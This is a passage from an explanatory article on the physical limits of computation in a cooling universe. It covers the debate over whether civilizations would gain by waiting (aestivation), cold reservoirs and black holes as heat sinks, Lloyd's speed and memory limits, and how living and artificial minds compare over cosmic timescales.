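N(T, T_R) = (C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

Here T_R is the temperature of the reservoir, T is the temperature of the sky, and C is the energy needed to warm the reservoir by one kelvin, now 2,000 joules. The blocks allow 1.8 × 10^28 erasures with today's sky at 2.7 kelvin, and 2 × 10^58 with the sky at its lowest temperature. At this stage waiting does multiply the number of erasures by about 10^30, as Sandberg and colleagues said.

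A civilization would lose nearly all of this gain if it kept using the temperature difference between the blocks and the sky as the sky cooled. Once the blocks are as cold as the sky, a small further drop in the sky's temperature allows very few erasures. Halving the size of each drop doubles the number of drops but quarters the erasures from each, so the total shrinks towards zero as the drops get smaller.

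The early erasures, by contrast, take almost nothing from the number possible later. Suppose the civilization had left the blocks at 400 and 100 kelvin until the end and then run both against the coldest sky. The formula, applied to each block, gives a total higher by 4.7 × 10^25, exactly the number of bits it could have erased at the start. Each bit erased early therefore means one fewer later, rather than 10^30 fewer. The large loss of future erasures comes from letting heat escape into a warm sky.

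#### When waiting does pay

According to Bennett and colleagues, a civilization has no reason to wait unless it already controls all the matter it can reach, well enough to stop heat leaking away, and that matter has reached a single temperature.

Even then, the civilization could put off waiting by building a large insulated box and trapping some of the background radiation in it. The box is a new cold reservoir, and an engine can run between it and the warmer matter. Because the entropy goes into radiation that the civilization still controls, the process can be reversed later. The civilization can repeat this until it runs out of matter for boxes.

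If this reply is right, a civilization would still gain much of the benefit of waiting, but it would have no reason to stay idle in the meantime. To maximize its total amount of computation, it would take control of matter as quickly as it could and stop stars from radiating heat into space. Hanson adds in *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* that it would need to stay active to defend itself. Aestivation is therefore a poor explanation for why we see no alien civilizations.

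Bennett and colleagues admit that their model is crude. It treats the background radiation as an endless heat sink, but a civilization can reach only a finite number of its photons. They say this could undermine both their argument and the one they criticise. They also leave open how well anyone could insulate matter over such long periods.

Two papers report the criticism without rebutting it. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) mentions thermodynamic objections to aestivation and objections about the opportunities lost by waiting. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, describes both sides and proposes a search that does not depend on which side is right, because even a sleeping civilization would need some working equipment.

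#### Finding cold places now

A civilization can also go where it is already cold. Garrett calculates that an object 550 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is would settle at about 12 kelvin. A computer there could perform 25 times as many erasures per joule as one at 300 kelvin. But cold objects radiate little heat, so a flat radiator at 12 kelvin needs 425 square metres for each watt, about 390,000 times as much as at 300 kelvin. A machine that used 20 watts, as a human brain does, would need a radiator of 8,500 square metres, somewhat larger than a football pitch.

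The largest black holes are colder still. One with a billion times the mass of the Sun has a temperature of about 6 × 10^-17 kelvin, so erasing a bit and releasing the heat into it would in principle take about 40 million billion times less energy than releasing the heat into today's cosmic background radiation. Sandberg and colleagues note that such a black hole will stay colder than the background radiation for another 520 billion years. Nobody has shown how to deliver waste heat to a black hole efficiently enough to achieve this saving.

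### Other limits

#### Speed and memory

Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, asked how fast a computer could be if engineers could control every particle in it. Quantum mechanics limits a system with energy E to

2E / πħ

operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. If all the mass of a one-kilogram computer counts as energy, the limit is 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Dividing the energy among more processors does not change the total, because each processor becomes slower.

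The computer's greatest possible entropy limits its memory. A kilogram confined to a litre can hold about 2 × 10^31 bits, but only as a plasma at nearly 600 million kelvin, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Heat would become a problem long before speed did, because even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the Sun. Lloyd also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter with one bit on each atomic nucleus. It could store about 10^25 bits and perform 10^40 operations per second. That speed is still at least 10^23 times Sharma's highest figure for a brain.

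*Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives limits tighter than Lloyd's by a factor of a thousand for parallel computation and a billion for serial computation. Both sets of limits apply to computation per second, so they matter to a civilization that needs results quickly, but one that can wait as long as it likes will run out of negentropy first.

Negentropy limits memory as well. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) explains that the number of blank bits anyone can prepare from a system is at most its negentropy. A reversible computer needs blank bits to hold its intermediate results, so it needs some negentropy even if it never erases anything. The amount of matter available sets a separate limit, because each bit must be stored in something. Sandberg and colleagues put the practical maximum for a supercluster at about 10^69 bits.

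#### Distance and time

A signal takes 326 million years to cross the supercluster in this example. This delay hardly matters to a civilization of separate minds, but a single mind spread across the whole supercluster could have only a few dozen thoughts in a period as long as the present age of the universe if each thought required a signal to cross it.

A computer should be small if its work must happen in sequence. In Lloyd's one-kilogram, one-litre computer, each bit can flip about 10 billion times while light crosses the machine, so most of the work has to be local. Compressing the same kilogram into a black hole would let every part communicate within about one operation, but the black hole would hold only 4 × 10^16 bits and would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds.

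The expansion of space will also cut groups of galaxies off from one another, in roughly 100 billion years for those near us. Distant matter is therefore useful only to a civilization whose goals don't require staying in touch, such as one that wants as many happy minds as possible to exist.

A deadline has a limited effect on the best plan. If a civilization has a fixed store of energy and spreads its use evenly over the time available, the number of bits it can erase grows only as the fourth root of that time, so having 16 times as long lets it erase only twice as many. But if dark energy grows denser over time, the lowest available temperature will rise, and early computing will be more efficient than later computing. Krauss and Starkman found that in one such case, computers spread across space would outperform a central one by a factor of up to 10 billion because they could start sooner.

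#### Which limit binds

| What the civilization wants | What limits it | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| As much computation as possible, ever | Negentropy | Start early, run slowly and keep heat out of the warm sky |
| As much computation as possible from a limited mass of equipment | Matter | Run hot, close to a star |
| One long chain of reasoning, finished soon | The speed of light and the removal of heat | Build a small, fast machine |
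| To remember everything | Matter and blank bits | Store more and compute less |
| To think forever | The lowest temperature | Nothing known works if dark energy stays constant |

The second row relies on a rule Garrett takes from Wright that doubling the computing done by a complete shell around a star takes 16 times as much mass, because colder machines need much larger radiators. Garrett thinks old civilizations are more likely to be short of energy than of matter, so they would probably build cold machines, but accepts that nobody can settle this in advance.

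### Living and artificial minds in the cold

Over these timescales, artificial minds appear to have three advantages, since they could pause, run slowly and work in the cold.

A digital mind can pause for a billion years and notice nothing, provided its storage survives. Sandberg and colleagues cite a calculation in which a system that slowly adds backup copies has some chance of lasting forever, if matter itself does. Living things can pause too, as frozen embryos show, but a frozen brain would have no backup and could not repair the damage radiation caused while it was frozen.

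Running slowly is also easier for a machine than for a brain, because the machine's owner can set its clock to any speed. Dyson noted that when a snake or lizard cools, its metabolism slows exponentially rather than in proportion to its temperature. So a living brain cannot save energy by thinking at a millionth of its normal speed and temperature, and it would freeze long before it got that cold.

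Running a mind cold gives less advantage than it seems to, because a mind can be warmer than the place where its heat ends up. A human body gives off about 100 watts at roughly 310 kelvin. An ideal heat engine running between that body and today's sky could turn more than 99 of those watts back into useful work, and the waste would shrink towards zero as the sky cooled. A warm, well-insulated colony could therefore gain almost as much from a colder universe as a cold computer could, if it could turn the recovered work back into food. Bennett and colleagues say their argument applies to any activity that needs negentropy, not only computing. A cold computer would need neither heat engines nor food factories, though, and real ones would waste far more than ideal ones.

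How much efficiency matters depends on how many minds there are. The energy in the supercluster example could power eight billion human bodies for about 7 × 10^42 years if all of it could be turned into food. If protons decay, a human population of today's size would run out of matter long before it ran out of energy. Efficiency becomes decisive only for a civilization that wants as many minds as possible, or that has to compete with one that does.

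The comparison also depends on Dyson's first question, whether consciousness requires living matter or only the right structure. If structure is enough, a human mind could in principle move into cold hardware and have the same advantages as an artificial one. If living matter is required, machines could go on computing after no warm places remained, but without experiencing anything.
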